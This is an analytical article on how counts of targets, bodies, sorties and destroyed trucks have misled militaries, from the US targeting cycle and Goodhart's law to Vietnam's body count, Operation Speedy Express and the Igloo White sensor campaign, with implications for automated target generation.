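# Target counts as a measure of military performance, and their effect on automated target generation

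## How targets are nominated and why counts mislead

A target count is the number of people, objects or places that an armed force proposed for attack, struck or destroyed in a given period. Commanders and ministers have long used such counts to judge how well a unit or campaign is doing. The best-known is the body count, the tally of enemy dead by which American commanders judged their units in Vietnam. Air forces have counted sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), and intelligence staffs have counted the new targets they found each day. Some armed forces now use automated target generators, software that searches data and proposes people or objects as targets, which can raise the daily total with little extra labour.

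A campaign objective is the result a government is fighting for, such as making an army withdraw or stopping rocket fire on its towns. Strikes serve that objective only if they are well chosen, and the total number of strikes doesn't show how well they were chosen.

Armed forces want a growing number of targets. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the British defence institute RUSI, contrasts counter-terrorism, where a force might mount a planned operation once every few weeks, with industrial war, where there might be hundreds of targets a day. It mentions one European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day.

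### From objective to strike

A targeting cell is the staff group that finds, documents and nominates targets for a commander. In an older US Army manual, *FM 6-20-10*, the cell's members come from the fire support, intelligence, operations and plans staffs. A target nomination is a proposal, with supporting evidence, that a commander approve something for attack.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the procedure for American forces as a cycle of six phases, though staffs often work on several at once. To see how the phases fit together, suppose a commander wants to halt an enemy armoured division and the staff suspect its fuel supply is the weak point.

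The cycle begins when the commander states what the operation is for, which kinds of target matter most and what the staff may do to them. In this phase the staff also propose the measures they will later use to judge success, and the commander approves them.

A targeting cell does most of its work in the second phase, target development. Analysts start from a system, here the fuel system, and work down to its components (wells, pipelines, refineries, depots), then to single sites, then to the part of a site whose loss would stop it working. For each site they estimate how much the system depends on it and how easily the enemy could absorb the loss. They use several terms to describe why a perfect hit can achieve nothing. "Cushion" is the disruption a target can take and still function. "Recuperation" is the time and cost of getting it working again. "Depth" is the delay between stopping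 a target's activity and any measurable effect on the system's output. For example, if the division already holds six weeks of fuel near the front, losing a refinery will not halt it this month.

A site that passes this analysis moves through a series of lists. An analyst opens an electronic folder on it, and once the folder meets the required standard, the site becomes a candidate. Intelligence agencies may vet it by checking that the folder describes it correctly. A board then validates it by confirming that a strike would fit the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war. Air, land and naval commands nominate validated targets for a given period, and the staff merge them into one list in order of priority. If the list holds more targets than the available forces can strike, the staff draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out.

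In this second phase, the staff are supposed to link targets to the campaign objective, first when they analyze the fuel system and again at validation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want targets "logically and causally tied to objectives at all levels", and they expect the reasoning behind each nomination to reach the units that carry out the strike. The link is therefore an argument that takes one person hours to write and another hours to check. Vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional because vetting every target would strain their capacity, so the more nominations a cell sends up, the smaller the share that outsiders can examine.

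In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons or other means to the vulnerable part of the target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander approves, amends or rejects the priority list, and planners assign forces and issue orders. In the fifth, execution, units plan their missions, and the staff check that each target is where they thought it was and still contributes to the objective.

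Combat assessment is the last phase of the targeting cycle. It includes damage assessment, which examines the physical damage from a strike, then whether the target has stopped functioning, then the state of the whole target system. The first report is due one to two hours after the information arrives, and usually records a hit or a miss based on a single source. The effects the commander wanted may take days, weeks or months to appear, and indirect effects may take longer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff leave effects beyond the target system, except civilian harm, to the wider assessment of the operation. They warn that if the desired effect is stated vaguely, a mission can hit the right target at the right time and still fail to achieve the objective, and they tell staffs not to settle into "simply servicing a list of targets".

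### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

A measure of performance records what a unit did, such as the files it completed, the targets it nominated or the bombs it dropped. A measure of effectiveness records whether those actions brought the campaign objective closer. In the fuel example, the number of depots destroyed is a measure of performance, and the distance the division can still drive is a measure of effectiveness.

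The Joint Chiefs of Staff reprint a case from an article by US Army officers that illustrates the difference between measuring performance and measuring effectiveness. On the night of 16 September 2003, an American gunship attacked fighters outside a remote village in Afghanistan's Sami Ghar mountains, and the damage assessment listed eight dead. Later intelligence indicated that fighters in the area had been ordered to split into teams of two to five so as not to present a large target. The officers took this as confirmation that the attack had helped deny the enemy a sanctuary. The death toll is a measure of performance, while the order to disperse is evidence about effectiveness. But the order may also have helped the fighters, since small teams are harder to find and strike.

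Measures of performance are easier to collect because they arrive quickly, as the reporting times above show, and are numbers from the start, whereas an enemy's willingness to keep fighting has to be inferred. They are also under the unit's control. A cell can decide to open twice as many folders tomorrow, but it cannot make the enemy retreat. An article in Small Wars Journal about advisers to foreign armies describes how lasting results, such as a partner force that can plan without its advisers, become lower priorities because they "mature off-cycle and resist quantification".

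The same quality that makes a measure of performance convenient also makes it easy to manipulate. Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues (2022) define the problem as one of reward in *Goodhart's Law*, a report for CNA, the American research organisation that includes the Center for Naval Analyses. They say that rewarding people for a measurement gives them a reason to manipulate it.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the four variants

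The law in that report's title comes from monetary policy. In 1975, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *On consequences of Goodhart's law* (Charpentier, 2022) credits the broader, popular version to Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist: "when a measure becomes a goal, it ceases to be a good measure."

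Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in 1979. Campbell's law holds that the more officials rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. ModelThinkers quotes him as saying that test scores, once they become the goal of teaching, "lose their value as indicators of educational status and distort the educational process". The distortion matters more for targeting. A commander who presses for a higher count may get a different set of strikes as well as worse information.

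*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways a measure can diverge from its goal, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The targeting examples in the table are invented.

| Variant | How the link breaks | Targeting example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure matches the goal imperfectly, so picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors | A cell sends up its highest-confidence files, and many scored high because an informer exaggerated |
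| Extremal | The link held in the ordinary range and fails outside it | More files meant more useful strikes up to five a day; at forty a day, analysts are documenting empty buildings |
| Causal | Measure and goal moved together without one causing the other | Pilots hit the most vehicles when the enemy retreats, because retreats fill the roads; hunting for vehicles does not start a retreat |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims games the measure | A unit with a quota lists one compound as four targets, one for each building |

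The regressional variant is often the mildest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows when it becomes harmful, using a simple model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare, selecting for high M weakens the measure only slightly. If large errors are common enough (formally, if the discrepancy has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's), the correlation with G turns negative among the top values of M, because the highest scores are the result of huge errors. Errors in target files may well be of this second kind, with most of them small, such as a wrong floor or hour, and a few total, such as a file on a barracks that became a clinic years ago.

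Goodhart and Campbell described what happens to the measure. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained what happens to the work. In their model an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can observe results on some of them better than on others. When the tasks compete for the employee's time, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. With one task of each kind, the best strength of reward is proportional to

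b₁ − k × b₂

where b₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, b₂ the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task, and k the amount of unmeasured effort that the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. If k is close to 1, as it will be when both tasks come out of the same working day, and the unmeasured task is worth as much as the measured one, the formula gives roughly zero. The employer does best to offer no reward for the count at all. This depends on an assumption that employees do some of the unmeasured work unprompted, from habit or professional pride. If they would do none of it, a flat salary buys nothing either.

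A targeting cell is measured on producing target files but not on checking them. The result applies even without bonuses, because praise, promotion and the commander's attention at the morning briefing are also rewards.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a cell has 40 analyst hours a day. If its analysts spend eight hours on each file, 90% of the files are sound, meaning that the person or object is what the file claims. If they spend one hour on each, 40% are sound. The enemy has only ten targets whose loss would bring the campaign objective closer, and a generous assumption is that the analysts come to those ten first in both cases.

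| First day | 8-hour files | 1-hour files |
|---|---|---|
| Files produced | 5 | 40 |
| Sound files | 4.5 | 16 |
| Unsound files | 0.5 | 24 |
| Worthwhile targets found (at most 10 exist) | 4.5 | 10 |

Before the limit of ten is applied, the switch to one-hour files looks defensible. The count rises eightfold and the number of sound files more than triples, from 4.5 to 16 a day, but unsound files rise from one every other day to 24 a day. Because the switch adds 11.5 sound files and 23.5 unsound ones, it is worthwhile only if acting on an unsound file does less than about half as much harm as acting on a sound one does good. A commander could reasonably accept that exchange if later checks catch most of the unsound files or if mistaken strikes hit empty fields, but not if they hit families.

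With the limit of ten, the fast method adds at most 5.5 worthwhile targets on the first day and the same 23.5 unsound files, so the tolerable harm per unsound file falls to less than a quarter of the good done by a worthwhile target. The fast method reaches the limit after 25 one-hour files, ten of them sound. The remaining 15 hours produce nine unsound files and six sound files on targets that do not matter.

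The careful cell finds the last of the ten worthwhile targets during its third day. By the end of that day it has produced 15 files, 1.5 of them unsound. The fast cell has produced 120, 72 of them unsound, and has found the same ten targets. Its extra output saved only about two days, which could be decisive in a short war but is worth very little in a long one. Once all ten targets had been found, software that doubled the fast cell's output, with 40% of files still sound, would double the daily count without adding any worthwhile targets.

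Debates about targeting software tend to conflate two of the quantities in this example: how accurate each decision is and how many decisions the system makes per hour. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, benvanroo, who runs a defence-AI company and so has a stake in the subject, separates them. The limit of ten adds a third quantity, the number of targets worth finding, which neither accuracy nor speed can raise. This quantity is also the hardest to measure in a real war, so the example illustrates the problem but doesn't show where any actual cell stands.

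Tollast and colleagues warn that faster, decentralised targeting without coordination between staffs risks "wearing down but not defeating the adversary". Units could use direction-finding equipment to hunt drone crews one after another. Each crew would be a sound target, but Tollast and colleagues note some evidence from Ukraine that such hunting can divert reconnaissance from supply hubs whose loss would matter more.

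### What CNA advises

The summary of CNA's *Goodhart's Law* describes manipulated measures as common in defence work, citing body counts and the readiness rates of fighter aircraft as examples. It first advises analysts to use measures of effectiveness instead of measures of performance "whenever practicable and possible". This qualification is significant because CNA also acknowledges that measures of effectiveness are sometimes impossible to define or quantify.

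Most of the remaining advice therefore concerns how to live with measures of performance. CNA recommends that analysts generate new data scientifically rather than harvest existing data, use data that the measured organisation did not produce, and collect it secretly or after the activity is over. They should define measures that are hard to manipulate, cover all the relevant characteristics instead of a representative few, change the measures randomly over time, and have a team try to game each measure before anyone adopts it. Organisations that employ analysts should train them in the subject, make it part of peer review, and return to direct measurement in the field, as the first operational researchers did. CNA concedes that all this adds work for managers who are already short of time and money, and that the harm it prevents is easy to dismiss because it lies in the future.

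The item about outside data is probably the most useful of these for a targeting cell, and it runs against current practice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff would ideally have the analyst who developed the target do the damage assessment or help with it. That analyst has the advantage of knowing which part of the site mattered and what its normal output was, but this arrangement also lets the person who argued for the strike help judge whether it worked. An outside assessor would have less to gain from a favourable verdict but would start out knowing much less about the refinery.

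## The body count in Vietnam

*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army assessed itself in Vietnam, starts with the Normandy campaign of 1944. Allied generals there counted the troops ashore, the ground they held and the Germans they killed or captured, and a gain in any of these brought victory closer. The American ground forces that reached South Vietnam in 1965 had no comparable way to measure progress. Their government wanted the South Vietnamese state to survive and had no plan to conquer the North, so they had no enemy capital to advance on. They fought the Viet Cong, who were southern communist insurgents, and units of the North Vietnamese Army. Neither held a front line, and both could return to a district once the Americans left.

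Any unit could count enemy dead, usually on the same day. Killing enemy troops was also part of the American plan for winning. General William Westmoreland led Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave him his goals for the year. Several concerned the population, such as raising the share of people living in secure areas and pacifying priority districts, which meant bringing them under the Saigon government's control. Another was to wear down enemy forces "at a rate as high as their capability to put men into the field". According to Daddis, Westmoreland treated the goals as a sequence, with attrition first and pacification afterwards.

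### The crossover point

American planners called the moment when enemy losses overtook enemy replacements the crossover point. The arithmetic behind it is simple:

next month's force = this month's force + replacements − losses

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enemy has 200,000 soldiers and can replace 8,000 a month. If the Americans kill 10,000 a month, the force shrinks by 2,000 a month. If they kill 7,000, it grows by 1,000 a month, even though 7,000 deaths could look like progress in a briefing.

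Losses are a term in this theory's equation, so a commander who took a higher body count as a sign that the war was getting shorter was reasoning correctly from his premises. The count therefore looked like a measure of effectiveness, even though units produced it in the same way as any measure of performance.

The weak premise was that the Americans controlled the enemy's losses and that the enemy's rate of replacement was roughly fixed. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) argues that they vastly underestimated both the casualties the enemy was prepared to take and how far it could control its losses by declining to fight. In the invented example, an army that found 10,000 deaths a month too many could avoid battle for a season, lose 5,000 a month and grow by 3,000. A falling count could therefore mean that the enemy was close to collapse or that it was resting.

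Operation Attleboro shows the theory in practice. In the autumn of 1966, Westmoreland sent troops into Tay Ninh province, near the Cambodian border, to destroy a Viet Cong division. By late November, 18 American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions had taken part, and aircraft had flown more than 1,600 sorties and dropped 12,000 tons of munitions. General William DePuy, one of the American division commanders, found the results extremely satisfying. Daddis calls the American gains ephemeral and argues that commanders who concentrated on enemy formations overlooked the political organisation in the villages, from which the Viet Cong drew much of their power.

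### From the patrol to headquarters

A body count began with whoever reported the kill. Major William Taylor, who served with the 9th Infantry Division in the Mekong Delta, described one such report to Turse (2008) in *A My Lai a Month*. Taylor was flying over rice paddies with Colonel Ira Hunt, a senior officer of the division, when the door gunner opened fire. Hunt told him they had just killed two Viet Cong, and then reported the kills. Taylor had seen no weapons and nobody had shot at them, so he asked how Hunt could tell. Hunt said the people wore black pajamas. Taylor said he thought farm workers wore them too, and Hunt replied that in this area they did not.

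Ground troops could sometimes inspect the dead, but they could not count them all because the enemy removed many bodies. *Myth body counts were falsified*, an American veteran's defence of the figures, mentions wooden hooks that North Vietnamese soldiers used to drag their dead away. Units therefore added "probables", people they believed they had killed, to the confirmed dead. The veteran concedes that some commanders may have reported only the combined figure, but doubts that this was systematic. Staffs then estimated the enemy wounded with a formula from the world wars, two wounded for each man killed, so every false kill added three false casualties to the total.

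The count included civilians partly because of the rules for opening fire. In a "free-fire zone", an area whose residents the Americans had told to leave, troops could shoot without the usual restrictions, and they treated anyone who ran as an enemy taking evasive action. Turse told the American radio programme Fresh Air in 2013 that helicopter crews would hover over people in a field until they panicked and ran, then shoot them. Le Quan Cong, who led a Viet Cong platoon in the delta, later said that most of the dead were civilians because civilians ran while his soldiers held their positions.

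The officers who reported the body count to their superiors had reasons to want it high. In 1970 the Army's acting general counsel asked a respected Vietnam veteran for an internal review of the practice. The veteran wrote that an officer's career could depend on his record in Vietnam. Where commanders also tied leave, decorations and "stand-downs" (periods of rest away from combat) to the count, he thought the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible". Enlisted men also had reason to want a high count. Turse says officers in the delta knew they could not bring a unit in from the field without a body count, so a low count meant more days of exhaustion and danger.

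Short tours made this worse. Askonas notes that officers generally held a field command for six or twelve months, too little time to build a local government or win over a district, and that the body count was the one measure they could reliably raise before their evaluation. Holmström and Milgrom's model describes this situation. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts an exchange that Kinnard, who served twice in Vietnam, overheard between a general and a colonel who commanded a brigade. The colonel remarked that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find, and the general replied that brigade commanders were not, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

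Some commanders refused to take part. General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, said he did not know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot", according to HistoryNet.

In Saigon, the body count joined more than 180 other figures, including air-war sortie totals and scores from the Hamlet Evaluation System, which graded villages by how secure they were. The further the count moved from the field, the harder it was to tell whether the dead had been armed soldiers or unarmed people in black clothes.

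### Operation Speedy Express

From December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, fought Operation Speedy Express in the northern Mekong Delta, mostly in Kien Hoa province. Buckley (1972), in the Newsweek investigation *Pacification's Deadly Price*, put the force at 8,000 infantrymen, 50 artillery pieces and 50 helicopters, supported by 3,381 fighter-bomber strikes.

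| Measure | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy killed, as claimed | 10,899 | Army total, the same in Buckley, Turse and Askonas |
| People captured or detained | 2,579 | Askonas |
| American dead | 267 or 242 | Turse gives 267; another tally of Army figures gives 242 |
| Weapons captured | 748 | 688 individual and 60 crew-served weapons |
| Claimed kills per American death | 41 or 45 | Calculated from the rows above |
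| Claimed kills per captured weapon | 14.6 | Calculated from the rows above |

Turse gives the usual American kill ratio as about ten to one, and says that Ewell's division reported 76 to one for March 1969. A ratio that far above the average means either that the division's troops were several times better at fighting or that its reports contained far more error. Error seems more likely, as in the heavy-tailed model of Goodhart's law.

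The number of captured weapons strengthens that suspicion. Most armed fighters who die leave a weapon behind, and the weapons count probably remained informative because commanders pressed much less for weapons than for bodies. MACV attributed the gap between the two counts to several causes. Fighters could drop their rifles into canals and paddies, aircraft and night attacks accounted for a high share of the kills, the weapons were not always worth the lives that could be lost searching through booby traps, and many guerrillas carried no weapon of their own. Buckley rejected the last explanation outright, citing overwhelming evidence that virtually all the Viet Cong were well armed. The others are harder to dismiss, but Major Edwin Deagle, an officer in the division, analysed its statistics and found that his battalion, one of its ten infantry battalions, had captured 40% of the weapons.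 If that share held during Speedy Express, his battalion took about 300 weapons and the other nine averaged about 50 each. Canals and darkness alone are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference within one division, though the battalions may have faced different enemies.

A soldier who called himself "Concerned Sergeant" offered another explanation for the small number of captured weapons in a letter to Westmoreland in May 1970. Units had to hand in any weapons they claimed to have captured, he wrote, so they reported them as destroyed or lost in the water, even in the dry season, when many canals and paddies were dry. He also wrote that pressure for bodies led his battalion commander to get around a restriction on artillery fire. When an observer refused to shell a village because it was on the map of populated areas, the commander would declare that his troops were in contact with the enemy,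 which allowed the guns to fire. Turse identifies this commander as David Hackworth, who in a 2002 memoir blamed the slaughter of civilians on "the Ewell-Hunt drive to have the highest count in the land". The Army tentatively identified the sergeant, but Turse found no record that investigators contacted him. Westmoreland's staff ended the inquiry in September 1971.

The best outside evidence came from the civilian hospital in Ben Tre, the provincial capital. Its staff were not part of the division and had nothing to gain from its totals, so its records are the kind of data CNA recommends. Buckley and his colleague Alex Shimkin went through them and found 1,882 civilians with war wounds during the operation, 451 wounded by Viet Cong fire and 1,431 by American fire. In March, its best month by its own measure, the division claimed more than 3,000 kills, compared with a monthly average of about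 1,800. The hospital treated 343 people for wounds from American fire that month, compared with an average of about 240. These records understate the harm, because many of the wounded died on the way or went to Viet Cong clinics, and they can't establish how many of the counted dead were civilians.

Nobody has a precise figure for how many civilians were killed. An American official with long experience in the delta told Buckley that at least 5,000 of the 10,899 claimed kills were noncombatants. The insurgents' political organisation, the National Liberation Front, claimed in late 1969 that the division had slaughtered 3,000 people, mostly women, children and the old, in the four months to April. The Army's inspector general later estimated between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. Turse, on Fresh Air, described these as deaths within the body count, which would make civilians 46% to 64%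 of the claimed kills. The share would be lower if "casualties" included the wounded.

Ewell and Hunt denied all of this. In a 1974 book for the Army, they wrote that the claim of an obsession with body count "is not true" and that their methods had made the war less brutal. Hunt told Turse in 2006 that he found it unbelievable that troops would shoot innocent people just to raise a count. The sergeant's letter is compatible with part of that denial, since he wrote that he knew of no direct order to shoot civilians. But he charged that commanders demanded bodies and accepted any they got without asking who the dead had been.

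Despite the high body count, it is unclear whether the operation achieved its purpose of supporting a rapid pacification drive. Buckley reported a success by that standard, with Viet Cong control of Kien Hoa falling from 45% to 24% of the province and Saigon's troops setting up outposts there. But some of the gain may reflect villages losing their people. One elder told him that his village had 5,000 people before 1969 and none in 1970. Askonas says that pacification officials were furious because the division had undone years of their work. General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's successor, called the division's performance "magnificent" and promoted Ewell.

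### What the generals reported

Kinnard left the Army in 1970, took a doctorate and became a professor of political science. In 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. Frank Jones, of the US Army War College, summarises the results in a review of *The War Managers*, Kinnard's 1977 book. About 111 generals (64%) responded.

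Of the generals who replied, 61% answered that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio a "misleading device to estimate progress". At most 39% therefore thought the counts broadly valid, or fewer if some skipped the question. Kinnard's obituary quotes him as telling The Washington Post that 61% had called the count "grossly exaggerated", a stronger phrase than the form used.

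One respondent said that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief," meaning dismissal from command (reprinted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*). Another general wondered how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

The survey has limits. The generals answered in 1974, after the American withdrawal, when it was easy to blame subordinates' reports, and the third who did not reply may have thought differently. But those who replied had little reason to invent a flaw in statistics that had helped their careers. About 68% also said the war's objectives had been unclear or had needed rethinking as it went on, and a staff cannot design a measure of effectiveness if its commanders cannot state the objective.

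### The case for the count

Askonas, drawing largely on Daddis, offers the best defence of headquarters. He argues that Westmoreland knew the body count's limits and never relied on it alone. He also argues that artillery and bombing accounted for the largest share of reported kills, and he thinks assessors counted these more carefully than patrols counted theirs. He concludes from later information on North Vietnamese losses that the American estimates were probably off by no more than 15% or 20%. Errors may also have cancelled out, because units counted civilians and counted some bodies twice but missed soldiers who died under bombing or of wounds in places no American reached.

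A 20% margin of error is good enough for a historian who wants the scale of enemy losses. Finding the crossover point takes more precision, because it depends on the difference between two large numbers. In the invented example, the Americans claim 10,000 kills a month against 8,000 replacements. If a fifth of the claimed kills were not enemy soldiers, real losses are 8,000 and the enemy force is not shrinking. Errors that cancel out in the total still mislead the Army about individual commanders. If one division invents kills and another misses them, the total can be right, but the Army will promote the wrong general.

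Speedy Express also fits poorly with the idea that troops were more careful when they killed from a distance. MACV itself told Buckley that helicopter units had inflicted a high percentage of the casualties, many of them at night. But Speedy Express was one operation under an unusually aggressive commander, so it cannot refute an estimate for the whole war.

*Body counts and "success" in the Vietnam and Korean Wars* (Gartner and Myers, 1994) compares Vietnam with Korea, where commanders faced a similar difficulty. From the spring of 1951 the fighting in Korea was no longer mainly about taking ground, so territory was no longer a sufficient guide to who was winning. The comparison makes the count look less like one general's fixation and more like a measure armies adopt in wars of attrition. It also suggests that a body count might track success only when the army expects to win by killing,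 the dead can be identified as soldiers, and the enemy cannot withdraw when its losses become too high. Korea after 1951 came closer to these conditions than Vietnam did, because most of the fighting took place along a front line. In Vietnam the count made most sense for battles against large regular units, which is how Askonas defends it, and least sense in a farming district like Kien Hoa.

Daddis (2009) objects to the popular story for a different reason, arguing in *A Problem of Metrics* that the Army produced too many other reports for body count to have been its principal indicator. Headquarters did look beyond body counts, but a HistoryNet review of his book *No Sure Victory* says the Army also tended to count operations conducted, shells fired and ambushes set, which are measures of performance too. Daddis separates effectiveness, meaning how well units fought, from progress, such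 as the Saigon government's control over its territory, and the Army had far better numbers for effectiveness. Crane (2012), in a review of the book, writes that Daddis shows persuasively how the system "mistook effort for progress". He adds that the team drafting new American counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006 found measures of effectiveness and progress its hardest task.

*Embracing the Fog of War* (Connable, 2012), a study for the research organisation RAND with Vietnam and Afghanistan as its main cases, blames centralised, quantitative assessment itself. In the body count, a dead North Vietnamese regular in the mountains and a dead farmer in the delta each added one to the total in Saigon, although the first death weakened an enemy regiment and the second may have led others to join the enemy. An officer in the district could often tell the two apart, but nobody could once staffs had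 added them together, and better computers at headquarters would not have restored the difference. This suggests that Askonas is right to doubt that a more accurate count would have saved the system. He thinks the count could have stayed useful if MACV had gathered it in total secrecy, but the units that did the killing also did the counting and competed for promotion.

### Losses and Hanoi's decisions

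Even an exact count of the enemy soldiers killed each month would not have shown MACV how close the communists were to giving up. The American plan assumed that they would give up at some level of losses, but that level depended on the leaders in Hanoi, the northern capital. Leaders one month from abandoning the war would have lost as many men in the same battles as leaders ready to fight for another ten years.

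Evidence of Hanoi's willingness to keep fighting had to come from sources other than the body count, such as its bargaining positions or the number of troops it continued to send south. Heavy losses did weaken the Viet Cong, whom Jones describes as eviscerated by their Tet offensive of 1968. But 57% of the generals in Kinnard's survey still rated them skilled and tough fighters, and the North continued the war.

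In December 1965, two months before the Honolulu conference, President Lyndon Johnson asked McNamara whether it was true that no military action could guarantee victory. McNamara agreed, and said they had been too optimistic. In the spring of 1972, after seven years of American ground combat and three years after Speedy Express, North Vietnam launched a major offensive. Newsweek's introduction to Buckley's article reported that the offensive had weakened Saigon's hold on several provinces and on parts of the Mekong Delta.

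## Sortie rates and truck kills in the air war over Vietnam and Laos

While the Army in Vietnam counted bodies, the air forces counted flights and bombs. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017), an economics article on the bombing of South Vietnam, identifies sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped as the US Air Force's favoured measures. Both are measures of performance, and neither depends on whether the bombs hit anything. American aircraft flew 3.4 million combat sorties in Southeast Asia between 1965 and 1972.

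### Sorties over North Vietnam

Operation Rolling Thunder, the sustained bombing of North Vietnam, began in March 1965. According to Nalty (2005), in *The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history, its first purpose was to frighten the North's leader, Ho Chi Minh, into abandoning the war in the South. When he fought on, planners tried to weaken his army instead, and looked for one category of targets whose loss would cripple it. In 1966 they chose oil. Analysts reported that the strikes had destroyed 80% of the oil storage at the port of Haiphong, but the fighting in the South did not slacken. The North Vietnamese kept fuel in the big tank farms only briefly before moving it to small, camouflaged dumps, and they rapidly added more of these.

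Sorties were much easier to report than effects on the enemy's army. The rate over North Vietnam reached 12,000 a month. Comparing the Air Force and the Navy by sorties gave each service a reason to keep its rate up. During a bomb shortage in 1966, aircraft reportedly took off with partial loads so that the rate would not fall.

Flying aircraft with partial bomb loads raises a base's sortie rate without delivering more bombs, and it exposes more aircraft to enemy fire. Suppose a base has 120 bombs a day and each aircraft can carry six. With full loads, the base would fly 20 sorties. With two bombs per aircraft, it would fly 60 sorties to drop the same 120 bombs. If the defenders shoot down one aircraft in every 200 sorties, the base would lose one about every three days instead of every ten. Partial loads can have a sound reason, since a lighter aircraft can carry more fuel to reach a distant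 target, so they don't prove by themselves that a commander was protecting his sortie rate. Stronger evidence would be a sortie rate that held steady during a bomb shortage while bomb tonnage and the number of targets destroyed both fell.

McNamara judged the campaign by other evidence. He accepted that it had forced the North to use some 300,000 people to run, defend and repair its supply system. But the supplies still reached the South, and he thought heavier bombing would raise American losses without doing proportionate damage, so he began to look for another way to stop the supplies.

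### Igloo White

North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads, paths and rivers through the mountains and jungle of southern Laos. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, suggested a barrier of barbed wire and mines to slow the traffic and expose it to air attack. McNamara asked a group of scientists, the Jason Summer Study, to evaluate the idea that summer. They concluded that Rolling Thunder was having no real effect on the fighting in the South, and proposed a barrier of electronic sensors and aircraft that would cost about $800 million, not counting the aircraft. The Air Force built a sensor system in Laos called Igloo White. It was an early automated source of targets, because electronic devices made the first detection.

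Aircraft first dropped sensors in strings along the roads. Acoustic sensors hung in the trees by their parachutes and transmitted sounds from up to a kilometre away. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the ground and picked up the vibration of passing vehicles. A later device detected the electrical signals from petrol engines. In a trial in the spring of 1971, its readings matched those of neighbouring sensors about 80% of the time, but it could not detect diesel engines and sometimes reacted to lightning. Laying the strings was dangerous because a jet had to fly low, straight and level over anti-aircraft guns.

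The sensors' signals then went to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. Each relay aircraft carried 15 to 22 people. The Air Force tried to replace these planes with remotely controlled light aircraft, but it kept a pilot on board in case the radio link failed, and the engines proved unreliable.

At Nakhon Phanom, Task Force Alpha used computers to interpret the signals. Its staff had charted the position of each string of sensors, so a signal gave them a place and a time, and signals from successive strings gave them a direction and a speed. For example, if two strings are three kilometres apart and the second responds nine minutes after the first, the trucks are moving at 20 kilometres an hour and should reach a junction five kilometres further on in 15 minutes. Task Force Alpha could then send strike aircraft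 to the junction instead of to where the trucks were last detected.

The process was less automatic than this outline suggests. An analyst listening to an acoustic sensor might fail to locate a sound without knowing the terrain and roads, and people had to decide when to switch on the newer sensors, because constant use drained their batteries. Nalty also notes that most of the information about the trail came from people looking for trucks, mainly air controllers in light aircraft and the crews of armed patrols.

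The last step, the air strike, was the most difficult. CHECO (2020), a wartime Air Force history now online, records that Task Force Alpha could detect truck movements throughout its area of southern Laos. However, earlier campaigns had little success using this near-immediate information to direct aircraft, except in one type of operation. More sensors would have produced more detections but would not have helped a pilot find a moving truck at night under a jungle canopy.

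### Trucks destroyed

From the autumn of 1968 to the spring of 1972, the Air Force led seven successive campaigns against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, all named Commando Hunt. They were meant to keep North Vietnam from building up for an offensive while American troops withdrew. Because supplies that never arrived were hard to count, the campaigns came to be judged largely by the number of trucks that aircraft destroyed or damaged.

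Aircrews claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,926 trucks during Commando Hunt V, in the dry season of 1970–71. Task Force Alpha estimated that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time, so the claims amounted to hitting the whole fleet about six times in roughly seven months. This was possible, because the North Vietnamese could import new trucks and repair damaged ones, which might then be hit again. About half of the claims were for damaged trucks, but losing even 10,000 trucks would have forced the North Vietnamese to replace the entire fleet every ten weeks. General William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war, said later that claims had at times exceeded the total number of trucks by a factor of two.

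The Air Force tried several times to check the claims. In the dry season of 1969–70, it sent two reconnaissance jets to photograph stretches of road early each morning, hoping to find wrecks before the enemy dragged them away. In the first six weeks the photographs confirmed seven of 103 reported kills. Some wrecks could have been missed because crews sometimes reported the wrong coordinates and bad weather could delay a flight by a day or more. The test was therefore inconclusive, but the other 96 claims remained unconfirmed, and the Air Force did not lower its totals.

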